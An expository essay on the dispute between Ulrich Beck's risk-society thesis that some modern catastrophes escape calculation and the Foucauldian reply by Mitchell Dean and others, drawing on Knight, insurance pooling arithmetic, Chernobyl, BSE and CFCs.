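# The Foucauldian critique of Beck's risk society and the question of incalculable hazards

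## Risk, uncertainty and government: what the dispute is about

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck uses the term "risk society" for a society preoccupied with hazards that its own industry and science have produced. In 1986 he argued that industrial societies' methods of predicting losses and insuring against them no longer worked for the worst of these hazards, such as nuclear accidents. The sociologist Mitchell Dean, who draws on Michel Foucault's studies of government, answered at the start of *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (1999) that risk is a way of representing events so that people can calculate and govern them, so no risk can be incalculable. The criminologist Pat O'Malley, working in the same tradition, has written at length about how governments and insurers act on the future when they lack good statistics. In the textbook *Risk*, Lupton counts the risk society and the Foucauldian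 approach as two of the three main social theories of risk, alongside the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work on culture and danger.

The dispute is about whether some modern hazards are beyond calculation, or whether calculation is something institutions do, with varying success, to any hazard. On the first view, the limit lies in the hazards themselves, and insurers and officials cannot remove it, however ingenious they are. On the second, it depends on institutions' techniques and willingness to pay, so a new technique or more money can move it. The disagreement is partly about words, because the two sides mean different things by "risk". It is also about whether to study the damage a reactor can do to a region or the way an underwriter assesses the reactor.

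### Measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty

A hazard, such as a river above a town or a frayed cable, is a thing or process that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has measured it. In ordinary technical usage, a risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause that harm. Nick Fox, in a chapter of Lupton's 1999 collection *Risk and sociocultural theory*, quotes a British Medical Association guide that distinguishes the two words this way. For Dean, by contrast, a risk is the representation of an event in a form that people can calculate and act on. Uncertainty covers futures that people judge by estimate, experience or imagination because they have no reliable frequencies to go on.

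That last contrast goes back to the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. He wanted to explain why entrepreneurs make a profit when competition ought to push prices down to costs. Accidents with a known rate do not explain it, because producers can treat them as a cost. In the champagne trade, for example, a fairly constant share of the bottles burst, and the producer added the breakages to the price, as with labour or materials. Knight concluded that only uncertainty that cannot be converted into a cost in this way leaves room for profit.

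Knight separated three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can work out the chance of a six from the shape of the die, without throwing it. An insurer can't work out the chance of a house fire this way and has to count how many houses of a given sort burned in past years. The third way is to estimate, when there is no valid basis for sorting cases into classes. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer goes over the figures, forms an opinion and may express it as a probability, but there are too few similar decisions to check that probability against a frequency.

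So the test is whether someone can place the case in a group of similar cases, and Knight acknowledged that this is a matter of degree. No two houses are exactly alike, but any case will fit into some group if the standard of similarity is loose enough. This makes it hard to draw a sharp border between calculable and incalculable things, because a person has to decide how alike two cases must be to count together.

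### What pooling does, and where it stops

Suppose that each of 10,000 houses has a 0.2% chance of burning down in a given year, and that each fire costs 200,000. A single owner's average loss is 400 a year, but in any one year the owner loses either nothing or 200,000. The expected number of fires across all the houses is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 a year. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically differs from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 4.5. In roughly 97 years out of 100, there will be between 11 and 29 fires.

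The expected bill is therefore 4 million, or 400 per house, which is the fair premium. Anderson and Brown (2005), in *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for trainee actuaries, call this the net premium, to which the insurer adds an amount to cover expenses and bad years. If the insurer adds 30%, the rate in one of their examples, each owner would pay 520 and the pool could cover 26 fires before expenses.

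Their note also gives the general result for *n* independent losses, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The total has mean *n*μ but a standard deviation of only √*n* × σ, so the spread relative to the mean is σ/(μ√*n*), which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. For one of the houses above, σ is about 8,900, some 22 times the mean loss, but for the pool of 10,000 the ratio falls to 0.22. Pooling does not prevent fires, but it lets owners replace an unpredictable loss with a predictable payment.

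All this depends on the insurer knowing the 0.2% and on the fires being independent. If the houses instead stand wall to wall and burn together or not at all, still with a known 0.2% chance each year, the average yearly loss is still 4 million and the fair premium is still 400. But the insurer now collects 4 million and pays no claims in almost every year, and owes 2 billion about once in 500 years. Anderson and Brown similarly observe that an insurer would not cover every shop in one area against fire.

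If an event has never happened, nobody can calculate its rate from past cases. A clean record is only weak evidence that the danger is small. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would leave fifty clean years about 60% of the time, and one with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would do so about 99.5% of the time. Fifty years without an accident therefore do little to show which figure is right, but the fair premium for a loss of 1 billion is 10 million a year at the first and 100,000 at the second.

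Knowing the true probability often helps. Knight allowed that uniqueness makes no difference to someone who knows the odds, since a gambler can place each wager in a different game and the laws of probability still hold over the whole series. He made an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. A loss large enough to wipe out an insurance pool falls under the same exception, because the pool has no later years in which to recover the loss.

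Insurers sometimes cover hazards whose probability they cannot calculate. Knight noted that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insured businesses against the chance that a royal coronation would not take place on schedule, and did so on something close to guesswork. Provided the guesses were conservative and competent, the premiums covered the losses, even though the ventures had nothing visible in common. Knight argued that the underwriter's judgements themselves form a rough class, within which mistakes tend to cancel out. Even in fire insurance, the standard example of pooling, insurers traded profitably and with considerable stability well into the twentieth century without actuarial tables, as O'Malley (2013) points out in *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society*.

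This kind of guesswork still requires many contracts, though. An underwriter with several hundred unusual contracts can absorb the losses from being badly wrong about a few of them, but one whose entire business is a single policy on the loss of a city has no other premiums to cover such a mistake.

Calling a catastrophe "incalculable" can therefore mean that it has no usable probability, that the loss has no limit or price, or that no institution is willing to bear it. One of these can be true without the others. Lloyd's priced and sold the coronation policy without a statistical probability to base it on. Insurers might all refuse to cover the terrace of houses that burn together, even though the probability and cost of a fire are known.

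### Realism and constructionism

Realists and constructionists about risk disagree over whether the 0.2% belongs to the houses or to the insurer's way of sorting them. Realists hold that risks exist in the world before anyone defines or measures them, so a good estimate comes close to the true figure. Constructionists hold that a risk takes shape only when people single out some possible harm, decide which cases belong together and judge how much the outcome matters.

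A visit to an American doctor shows the strengths of each view. The doctor enters a patient's details into a calculator and gets a ten-year risk of diseases caused by clogged arteries, mainly heart attacks and strokes. Clinical guidelines use this score to identify people likely to benefit from statins, which lower cholesterol. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* describes two such calculators, the pooled cohort equations of 2013 and the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023. The newer equations leave out race and add kidney function and a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code, among other things.

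Changing the equations can change a patient's estimated risk and recommended treatment even when the patient's health is the same. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* scored a group of patients with HIV using both sets of equations. The full PREVENT equations gave a lower risk for 97% of them. The average gap was 6.35 percentage points, and some patients would no longer have received a strong recommendation to take statins.

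A constructionist will say that this is how risks appear and disappear. A realist can reply that waiting ten years and counting the heart attacks would settle the matter. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared both sets of equations with what later happened to a large population. The 2013 equations overestimated the risk for the population as a whole. Among patients who had taken no statins, however, they came close to the observed rate in most risk bands, while PREVENT underestimated the risk.

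Some risk estimates fit the world better than others, and a constructionist has to accept that. But comparing estimates with observed heart attacks also requires choosing a reference class, and the data don't determine which one to choose. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it, while a planner forecasting hospital admissions needs to know patients' risk under the treatment they actually get. The same person belongs to both classes and has a different risk in each.

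Most constructionists accept that the heart attacks are real. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), argued that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". Fox goes further and treats hazards as constructions too, arguing that a thing counts as hazardous only after somebody has judged its likely result to be bad. On this view, a furred artery is not a hazard until someone makes that judgment. One can think that Fox overreaches and still accept Slovic's claim about risk. The parties to the present dispute do not divide neatly into realists and constructionists either. Critics usually take Beck for a realist, but Beck claimed to be both. Aradau and van Munster, in *Governing Terrorism through Risk* (2007), interpret this as the view that risks exist in the world while culture affects which of them people choose to treat.

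### Governmentality

Dean and O'Malley instead approach the matter through governmentality. Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, introduced this term in his 1978 lectures for the ways of thinking and the techniques that authorities use to direct people's conduct, and it now also names a research tradition. Miller and Rose, who did much to build that tradition in Britain, say in *Governing the Present* (2008) that to govern is to "conduct conduct". Many people who hold no public office govern in this sense. Miller and Rose study accountants, psychologists, social workers and factory managers, and another example is an insurer who lowers the premium for a house with a smoke alarm.

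Miller and Rose describe their main change of method as a move "from why to how". They trace how particular people came to see something as a problem, what knowledge those people relied on and what devices they used to act on it, rather than explaining a new institution by class interest or modernisation. Miller and Rose call the style of thinking a rationality and the apparatus of forms, instruments, offices and staff a technology, and they insist that neither works without the other. They also warn against being impressed when a remedy suits a problem, since people have usually shaped the two to fit. The heart score, for example, suits the statin because guideline writers use it to find people whom a statin would help.

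This is why writers in the tradition ask how a risk is produced and used before they ask how large it is. No one can say how large a risk is until someone has chosen a harm, a period and a class of cases, as the two heart calculators show. François Ewald, whose statement that nothing is a risk in itself opens Dean's chapter, belongs to the same tradition.

The size of a risk is also a poor guide to what will happen to the people concerned. In *Governmentality and the analysis of risk*, O'Malley compares the use of genetic risk factors in pregnancy, risk profiles against terrorism and speed as a risk factor in traffic. All three are government by risk, but the authorities see a different sort of problem in each, regard the people involved differently and want different results. O'Malley doubts that we can learn much about what they share from a general theory of risk.

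The approach is limited in scope. O'Malley (2008), in *Governmentality and Risk*, describes it as overwhelmingly concerned with plans and programmes, and little interested in why risk has become so prominent or how widely people accept what the planners propose. A researcher could reconstruct every step an insurer took to reach a premium of 400 and still not know whether the 0.2% estimate was right. This hardly matters for house fires, because next year's count will reveal a bad estimate. There is no such count for a disaster that has never happened, and people who live near the reactor may reasonably want to start with how bad it could be.

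## 1986 to 1999: Beck's claim that modern catastrophes escape calculation

Beck started with how bad an accident could be. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) points out that he conceived his book a few years before the Chernobyl explosion. The book came out in German in 1986, the year of the accident, and sold some 60,000 copies in five years. The English translation, *Risk Society*, followed in 1992. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne* (1987), an essay on everyday life after the nuclear and chemical disasters of 1986, Beck remarked that abbreviations such as GAU, which stands for the German name of the worst accident a reactor's designers plan for, had become regular front-page terms.

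Beck warned in the book's preface that he was not doing empirical social research and that his theory had no "methodological safeguards". His claims about insurers therefore rest on argument and a few well-known cases, not on a study of what insurers did.

### Hazards that come with wealth

The book's opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, begins with a change in what people in rich countries fight over. Where people are hungry, they fight mainly over who gets what, and most will accept some pollution to escape poverty. Once welfare states have reduced material need, that reason for accepting pollution weakens. Factories, farms and power stations still produce hazards along with goods, so people begin to fight over who has to live with the hazards. Beck thought West Germany had entered this transition by the early 1970s at the latest but had not completed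 it.

Beck expected readers to object that risk is as old as humanity. He answered that the risks Columbus took were personal, whereas nuclear fission and radioactive waste endanger people who never chose the risk. People had also destroyed forests for centuries by clearing and overcutting them, but in the 1980s trees in Norway and Sweden were dying from other countries' air pollution, even though the two countries had hardly any heavily polluting industry of their own. Beck's formula was "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", since wealth gives limited protection from pollution when rich and poor drink from the same water mains and breathe the same air.

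The newer hazards are also harder to notice. Medieval streets stank, and sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes before they could drown. People cannot sense radiation or pesticide residues, so they learn about them only from those who have instruments and theories, and some of the harm may not appear until the next generation. Beck also thought the cause of contamination had reversed, from too little sanitary technology to too much industrial production.

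This history is too simple. In *Revisiting Risk Society*, Uwe Lübken objects that floods and forest fires, which play no part in Beck's book, are also largely products of modernisation. Rivers do more damage than they used to partly because people have built houses and factories on floodplains. In the same volume, the historian Lawrence Culver adds that the Cold War fits Beck's description rather well, and that people already feared during the Cuban missile crisis that civilisation could end at any moment. Both objections weaken Beck's dating and his sharp distinction between natural and industrial hazards. They do less to weaken his claim about calculation, which requires only that some hazards have the features he describes, whenever they first appeared.

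### Why accident insurance no longer fits

Beck thought that industrial societies had found a workable answer to their earlier hazards. He told Culver and colleagues in 2010 that insurance was "the key answer" to the uncertainties that modernisation brings. When a machine crushed a worker's arm in the nineteenth century, people argued that the worker must have made a mistake and was therefore responsible. Insurance gave employers and workers a technical way to handle this conflict. In Chantraine and Cauchie's reading of Beck in *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité* (2006), insurance also helped to win consent for progress and allowed people to take still larger risks, because it made industrial accidents bearable.

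In *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk* (1995), first published in German in 1988, Beck described the settled state of affairs with an everyday example: "if a traffic accident occurs, the insurance pays". Mythen quotes the line in *Ulrich Beck A Critical Introduction* and lists some of the conditions this arrangement depends on. There must be an identifiable injury with an undisputed origin, and preferably a guilty party. Somebody must also be able to estimate how often such accidents happen and what compensation would be fair.

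In the central passage of the 1986 book, Beck denied that nuclear and chemical hazards meet these conditions. "Atomic plants, for example, are not privately insured or insurable," he wrote. He added that a nuclear accident is not an accident in the usual limited sense, because its effects outlast generations and injure people born years later and far away. Beck concluded that the calculation of risk, as scientists and lawyers had established it, "collapses".

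Blame also becomes hard to assign, as in Beck's example of poisoned soil. The farmer spread the chemicals, but European farm policy pushed them into intensive production, a company made the chemicals and officials licensed them. Each party can blame the others. Beck called this "organised irresponsibility", a phrase that also appears in a chapter title of *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*. An insurer or court that needs a culprit may not find one, even when nobody disputes that the soil is poisoned.

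Beck also accused risk scientists of doing harm by handling such hazards in the normal terms of risk, which he called "a false but nevertheless very effective way of legitimizing them". His example is the reactor safety study, which estimates only the accidents that can be quantified and so limits the hazard from the outset to what engineers can manage. Everything else becomes a "residual risk" that people everywhere have to carry. A later accident cannot strictly refute the study, because a forecast that something is very unlikely is compatible with its happening next week.

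In their introduction to the English edition, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe a finding of safety that depended on its assumptions. British farm workers complained that herbicides were damaging their health, and the government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, to investigate. The committee reviewed the laboratory literature and reported no risk. The workers returned with a larger dossier of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdote. Under further pressure, it repeated that there was no danger, but added the condition that manufacturers made the herbicide correctly and workers used it correctly. The workers knew that instructions got lost, that proper spraying equipment and protective clothing were often lacking, and that spraying went ahead in the wrong weather because the job had to get done.

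The case supports Beck's complaint that a calculation can make a hazard look acceptable, but it does not show that the hazard was beyond calculation. A committee that had recorded how people actually sprayed could have produced a better estimate. The same is true of Beck's attack on a German expert report which found that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". He replied that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. He also pointed out that a trace of poison too small to matter in any single product may matter to somebody who eats, drinks and breathes all of them. These are good objections, and a statistician could act on both by measuring smaller groups and total doses. Beck has to rely on the example of the reactor for his stronger conclusion that calculation itself collapses.

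### The four pillars

Beck made the argument more systematic in the essays he collected in *World Risk Society* (1999). As Chantraine and Cauchie summarise it, the worst nuclear and chemical hazards abolish the four pillars of risk calculation: compensation, limitation, security and calculation.

Compensation means that money can make up for a loss, or at least settle the claim. According to Beck, it fails when the damage is global and irreparable, because the bill then has no upper limit. The extreme case in the 1986 book is nuclear war, which also destroys the aggressor, so nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

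Limitation means that an accident is confined to one place and eventually ends, so somebody can add up the damage. Chernobyl is the standard counter-example. Mythen, citing Beck, reports that the safety procedure for nuclear accidents covered a radius of 25 kilometres. Fallout from Chernobyl came down on sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, and persisted there far longer than scientists had predicted. Some of the farmers began to suspect that the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield had been contaminating their land all along. Beck wrote in the 1990s that the injured of Chernobyl were "not even all born yet".

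Beck used "security" to mean both the precautions people take beforehand and the help that arrives afterwards, such as the fire brigade when a house burns. In 1986 he had already written of hazards so destructive that "action afterwards would be practically impossible". Everything then depends on prevention, but nobody can fully test the prevention in advance with nuclear technology, because engineers find out how safe a type of reactor is only by building some and running them.

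An insurer can calculate a premium only if it knows what counts as one event, how often such events happen and what they cost on average. An accident that has no end has no final cost, and nobody can list its victims if some of them have not been born yet. The insurer then lacks the figures it needs, even if it understands the mathematics.

The pillars can give way by degrees, and Beck seldom said how far they must give way before they count as abolished. Planners drew the 25-kilometre circle too small, but a limit may still exist, since scientists could measure the fallout in Cumbria and might have drawn a larger circle. A doctor who cannot say which future cancers Chernobyl will cause may still be able to estimate how many. Annihilation would abolish compensation entirely, but Chernobyl was not annihilation. By moving quickly between the two, Beck makes his argument about ordinary industrial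 disasters seem stronger than it is.

### The insurers' refusal as a test

If the pillars give way by degrees, Beck needed a way to tell when society had passed the limit. In his writings of the 1990s he used the private insurance market as the test. He argued that where insurers refuse cover because the possible loss looks too large or too unpredictable, society has crossed from calculable risks to threats that it cannot control. His essay *From Industrial Society to the Risk Society* (1992), whose argument goes back to a German version of 1989, extended this conclusion to society as a whole. In a passage that Mythen quotes, Beck wrote that nuclear plants had suspended the principle of insurance and that the result was "an uninsured society, with protection diminishing as the danger grows".

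The test is appealing because officials cannot dismiss an underwriter as frightened or ignorant as easily as they can a protester outside a reactor. Insurers make their living by accepting other people's risks and have no political reason to exaggerate the danger. The test also lets firms with their own money at stake, rather than sociologists, decide which hazards are too terrible.

But a refusal shows only that the insurer does not want the contract on the terms available, not why. *Versicherung von Nuklearrisiken* (2012), a set of slides from a nuclear law congress in Vienna, lists the difficulties that nuclear electricity posed for insurers. The risk was unknown and losses were infrequent, which made it hard to estimate a probability. An accident could be catastrophic. There were few plants to insure, so the pool was small. Losses could also accumulate, meaning that one event could bring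 claims on many policies at once.

More years of operation would make the probability of an accident easier to estimate, and a cap on the payout would limit the insurers' loss. Neither would create more reactors to share the cost, but insurers can share it among themselves, as they did in the nuclear pools they set up from 1956 onwards. A test based only on whether insurers refuse cover cannot distinguish hazards that nobody understands from those that insurers understand quite well but would prefer to avoid.

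### Three claims in one word

Beck's word "incalculable" has the same ambiguity. He begins his passage about atomic plants by saying that they are not insurable, which is a claim about institutions. He then describes accidents that outlast generations, which is about the extent of the loss. Next he writes "This means that" and announces the collapse of calculation, as if it followed from those two points. Some pages later, in his discussion of reactor studies, the "uncalculable threats" are those that engineers leave out because they cannot quantify them, so the problem there is a missing probability.

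Directly afterwards, Beck gives an argument that works even if the probability of an accident is known. However small that probability, he says, it is "too large when one accident means annihilation". He grants the engineers' estimate and objects to the harm they multiply it by.

If an accident has a yearly probability *p* and would cost *L*, the average yearly loss is *p* × *L*. If *L* has no limit, neither does the average loss, however small *p* is, provided *p* is above zero. In that case Beck is right that making the accident less likely does not solve the problem. If the loss is enormous but finite, a small probability does help. An accident that would cost 10 trillion and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million produces an average loss of 1 million a year, a modest premium for a power company. Like the owners of the terrace of houses that burn together, the company might still find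 no one willing to insure it, because a single claim could ruin the insurer.

Beck's term "incalculable" conflates the lack of a probability for the hazard, a loss without limit or price, and the lack of an institution willing to bear that loss. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the fatal human illness linked to BSE in cattle, had no usable probability at first. Mythen notes that at the height of the crisis, experts' estimates of how many people would develop it ranged from 100 to 1 million. That range was too wide for anyone to work out a helpful figure for the danger of having eaten beef. Yet the loss had a ceiling, since the disease could not affect more people than had been exposed to it, and hospitals could work out the cost of caring for a dying patient. Britain's National Health Service would treat the patients and bear that cost,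 however many there were.

Life insurance covers a loss that has no price. Actuaries know the death rate at each age very well, and companies compete to sell policies, but nobody supposes that the payout equals what a dead mother was worth to her children. The insurer promises an amount in advance, and the family bears the rest of the loss. In principle, insurance can work the same way for larger disasters. An insurer can agree to pay the first billion of the damage from an accident without anyone estimating the total cost, although the victims would still bear the rest.

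Institutions sometimes refuse to bear losses that they can calculate. Before 2014, insurers in most American states could deny someone an individual health policy because they had diabetes. Insurers had ample records of how often people with diabetes need treatment and what it costs, and those records gave them good reason to refuse. Some states ran public schemes for people who had been turned down, but patients whom no scheme would take had to pay for treatment themselves. By Beck's criterion, the insurers' refusal would place diabetes beyond the limit, along with the reactor, which he plainly did not intend.

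A severe nuclear accident may well qualify in all three ways, which is probably why Beck saw no need to separate them. The problem arises when he generalises to other hazards. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, complains that Beck lumps together nuclear accidents, genetic technology and environmental damage, and slides between calculable risks and dangers that are still hypothetical. Air pollution, for example, kills people every year and leaves plenty of data, so it does not lack a probability. Separating the three senses also clarifies what each side's evidence can show. Someone who finds an insurer willing to cover a reactor has refuted the claim about institutions, but has not supplied a probability or shown that the cover would pay for all the damage.

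### Social definition in the 1986 book

Much of Beck's 1986 book contradicts critics who read him as a simple realist. Beck argued that because radiation and toxins are invisible, the risks they pose exist at first only in what people know or claim about them. People can therefore magnify or minimise these risks, which are "particularly open to social definition and construction". This is why he expected scientists, lawyers and the mass media to gain political power.

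Beck argued that when a laboratory finds pesticide in breast milk, the finding becomes a risk of modernisation only once somebody supplies a cause. That means connecting a woman nursing her three-month-old son in a Munich suburb with the makers of agricultural chemicals and with the European rules that push farmers to overfertilise. Nobody can see that connection, and it always remains more or less uncertain. The finding also alarms people only because they have some idea of how they want to live, which no measurement can provide. For this reason Beck denied that anyone is an expert on risk. Once an accusation is public, sales can fall and markets can collapse whether or not the science behind it is sound.

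Beck thought that risks are, in one respect, "both real and unreal". Some damage, such as dying lakes and forests, has already happened. But people act mostly because of damage that has not happened yet, such as nitrate pollution of Germany's deep groundwater. In 1985 nitrate from fertilisers had barely reached that water because the soil was breaking most of it down, but nobody knew how, or how long this would continue. A forecast of such damage can change what farmers and governments do now, before the damage occurs.

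Beck uses the word "risk" in two senses. In one place he defines it as "a systematic way of dealing with hazards and insecurities" brought about by modernisation, which is close to Dean's usage. On the next page he says that by risks he means "above all radioactivity". Risk is a response to hazards in the first sense and the hazard itself in the second. The collapse of risk calculation could therefore mean either that a method has stopped working or that some hazards are beyond any method. Mythen observes that Beck was reluctant to define risk precisely.

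Chantraine and Cauchie, writing from the Foucauldian side, acknowledge that risks in Beck are both real and constructed, and they borrow Lupton's label "weak constructionist" for his position. They still call his approach realist, because he wants to rule on which risks are the true ones. Beck's discussion of dying forests supports their reading. People blamed bark beetles, squirrels and careless forestry offices before they blamed industrial emissions, and he describes in constructionist terms how each explanation made the dying trees a different sort of problem with different people at fault. But he also calls the talk of beetles and squirrels a "misdiagnosis", which he could do only if the trees had a real cause of death that didn't depend on what people said about it.

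## 1998 to 2009: Dean's argument that there are no incalculable risks, and Beck's reply

Dean began instead with the people who calculate risks. Dean's *Risk, calculable and incalculable* first appeared in the German journal *Soziale Welt* in 1998, and a version came out the following year in Lupton's collection. The chapter opens with a quotation from Ewald's 1991 work on insurance: "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." Ewald immediately added that anything can be a risk, because it depends on how people analyse the danger.

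Smallpox, which Foucault discussed in his 1978 lectures, helps explain how the first half can be consistent with people getting hurt. The disease killed people long before anyone counted the dead. In the eighteenth century, as Chantraine and Cauchie recount, the authorities began to think about it in terms of probabilities, asking what chance each person or group had of catching it, recovering or dying. Smallpox was a hazard throughout, but on Ewald's usage it became a risk only when people analysed it in this way, and it could become a different risk if they sorted the population by age instead of by town.

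### The argument in three steps

Dean packs the argument into the chapter's first paragraph. Set out in order, it goes like this:

1. Risk is a set of ways of ordering reality into a calculable form, so that people can govern events with particular techniques and for particular goals.
2. An incalculable risk would be something in calculable form that nobody can calculate, which is a contradiction.
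3. So nobody can define a society by its incalculable risks, or contrast it with an earlier society whose risks were mostly calculable.

The first and third steps stay close to Dean's wording. The second states the inference implied by "thus" in the sentence "It is thus not possible to speak of incalculable risks."

Dean also puts the first step in Kant's terms. For Kant, the senses supply what we see and feel, and the understanding supplies the concepts, such as cause, we use to judge it. Dean treats risk as one of these concepts, so a householder sees a swollen river and then judges it to be a risk. The comparison only partly works, because Kant thought nobody could do without the concept of cause, whereas people lived beside rivers for thousands of years without calculating risks. Dean therefore needs a historical version of Kant, which he takes from Foucault. On this view, a critic of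 risk should study the different methods of calculation people have used and the moral and political schemes in which they have used them.

This leads to Dean's second proposition, that the significance of risk lies in "what risk gets attached to". Suppose a road junction has twelve accidents a year. An insurer can use that figure to set local drivers' premiums, a council to argue for traffic lights, and the police to decide where to use a speed camera. The figure is the same in each case, but its effect on drivers depends on what it is used for.

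### A conclusion that is true by definition

If "risk" means a calculable form, there can be no incalculable risks, but there may still be incalculable hazards. Without contradicting Dean's definition, Beck can give up the word and keep the claim by talking about hazards with no usable probability, no limit or price for the loss, or no institution willing to bear it. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, places the production of non-calculable risks at the centre of Beck's theory, and it remains central if "risks" is replaced with "hazards". The idea of a society preoccupied with such hazards is also coherent, so Dean's third step doesn't follow either.

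Beck (2006) gave an example that fits this restatement in *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics. He recalled that some 45 years passed between the discovery of CFCs, which were used as coolants, and 1974, when the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that they destroy the ozone layer. (Beck somewhat conflates ozone depletion with global warming, but the example doesn't depend on that.) In 1950 no underwriter could have priced the damage, because nobody knew that CFCs caused any. Dean's vocabulary accurately describes CFCs as a hazard for 45 years and then a risk, but that description does nothing to prevent the damage from CFCs in refrigerators.

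Someone defending Dean could answer that the risk from CFCs was only uncalculated, not incalculable, because chemists could start measuring it once they understood the reaction. This is right, so a claim of incalculability must specify a date and a state of knowledge. But at any date there may be other chemicals whose hazards are unnoticed, as those of CFCs were in 1950. Nobody can count unnoticed hazards, so Beck cannot show that there are more of them now than in 1850.

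Another weakness of Dean's argument is that "a calculable form" is a very low standard. A manager can write down one in a million as the yearly chance of a reactor accident and multiply it by a guess at the damage to get a premium. The result is in calculable form whether or not the number has any basis. If Dean counts it as a risk, then every hazard is calculable, but in a sense so weak that Beck could agree. If Dean requires a number that somebody can check against experience, some hazards will not qualify, and the argument returns to Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. It is hard to find a meaning of "calculable" that makes Dean's conclusion both plainly true and incompatible with what Beck believed.

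Ewald's other remark, that "anything can be a risk", is a stronger claim. It implies that people can find a way of analysing any danger, however strange, that lets them act. No definition can guarantee this, because it depends on human ingenuity. One can test the claim by watching how insurers respond when a danger fits none of their tables, as happened after September 2001.

Ewald himself seems to have grown less sure. Ewald (2002), in *The return of Descartes's malicious demon*, wrote that the language of risk used to be enough to describe every type of insecurity, but that uncertainty was now reappearing. People consulted science "less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates". Ewald's wording is consistent with Dean's rule about words, because he calls what escapes calculation "uncertainty" and keeps "risk" for the rest. But he also contrasts a time when risk covered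 everything with a time when it no longer does, which is very close to the contrast between social orders that Dean had ruled out. Beck saw the use of this and cited Ewald on precaution twice in the 2006 lecture.

Other Foucauldians have not kept to Dean's rule. Aradau and van Munster, in an article that rejects Beck's thesis, write of "the incalculability of the risk of terrorism". Readers easily understand this phrase, because people ordinarily call a risk incalculable when something bad might happen and nobody can say how likely it is. Dean has stipulated how to use the word "risk", and others are free to use it differently.

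### Realist, uniform and totalising

The remaining objections to Beck do not depend on a definition. Chantraine and Cauchie fault his approach for being realist, for treating risk as uniform, and for being totalising, meaning that Beck tries to capture the essence of a whole epoch in one story. The labels are theirs, in French, and they refer readers to Dean's chapter for the reasoning. An early form of each objection appears in the chapter's first paragraph, where Dean denies that risk exists in reality, calls it "a set of different ways" of ordering reality, and refuses to contrast one social order with another.

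Dean's definition does not establish that realism is a fault, as the CFCs show. Chantraine and Cauchie have a better objection, which is that Beck assumed the risks of early industry already existed for insurance to respond to. As long as people blamed the worker whose arm a machine had crushed, they treated each accident as a separate case. For insurance to work, somebody first has to stop asking who was careless and ask how many arms a factory of that kind crushes in a year. The machine is equally dangerous either way, so a hazard can become calculable without changing. Beck, who judged whether a hazard was insurable by its nature, has no good account of how that happens.

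The reverse complaint is also fair. In *Contradictory Approaches?*, Metzner-Szigeth argues that constructivists neglect how industrial societies materially produce risks, while realists neglect how people construct them in communication. For example, a history of accident statistics that never mentions the speed of the machines would not explain why there were so many arm injuries.

The charge of uniformity is easier to sustain. Aradau and van Munster object that Beck gives risks the same features in medicine, energy, security and the environment. O'Malley thinks that the differences between ways of governing by risk may matter more to the people governed than the difference between risk and uncertainty, and Dean separates several kinds of risk, from insurance to clinical diagnosis. Beck did draw more distinctions over time. In 2006 he separated ecological and financial dangers, which are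 side effects of pursuing other goals, from terrorist attacks, which are intentional. That helps, but his critics wanted him to distinguish the methods people use on hazards rather than the hazards themselves, because two agencies can use quite different methods on the same bomb plot.

Critics of Beck's claim to describe a whole epoch usually worry that he generalised from West Germany. Aradau and van Munster trace his idea of risk to the German environmental struggles of the 1970s and doubt that it applies well to the war on terror. Beck had met the objection before. He recalled a distinguished colleague at a British conference asking whether the thesis had a "German taste", a taste of security and wealth that Britain could not afford. The BSE crisis broke out in Britain a couple of months later. That refutes the idea that only Germans have such problems, but one cattle disease cannot show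 that a single logic connects food safety, banking and terrorism.

Aradau and van Munster also deny that awareness of risk marks a new stage of history. They argue that governments have always worried about what might happen and tried to arrange the present accordingly. Their example is nuclear deterrence, in which each side built the capacity to strike back after a first attack and so, in a sense, insured itself against a future it could not know. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which societies become reflexive about catastrophe only later. Chantraine and Cauchie object on grounds of method, because they think the claim that modern society has begun to question itself is so general that research guided by it yields findings that are "not even wrong".

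They also acknowledge that Foucault himself told a story about an epoch. In the 1978 lectures, governmentality is a form of power that emerges in the sixteenth century, grows rapidly in the eighteenth and gradually comes to dominate older forms across the West. In his chapter, Dean criticises Beck for something his own tradition also does, although most of the research in that tradition stays closer to particular prisons, clinics and insurance offices.

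### Reflexive government

The chapter "Risk and Reflexive Government" in Dean's *Governmentality* (1999; second edition 2010) gives his own explanation of what Beck had noticed. It also discusses Beck's "reflexive modernisation", the idea that modern societies undermine their own basic institutions through the side effects of their success. Dean's "reflexive government" describes some of the same events, but it means that governments have made their own machinery the main thing they govern.

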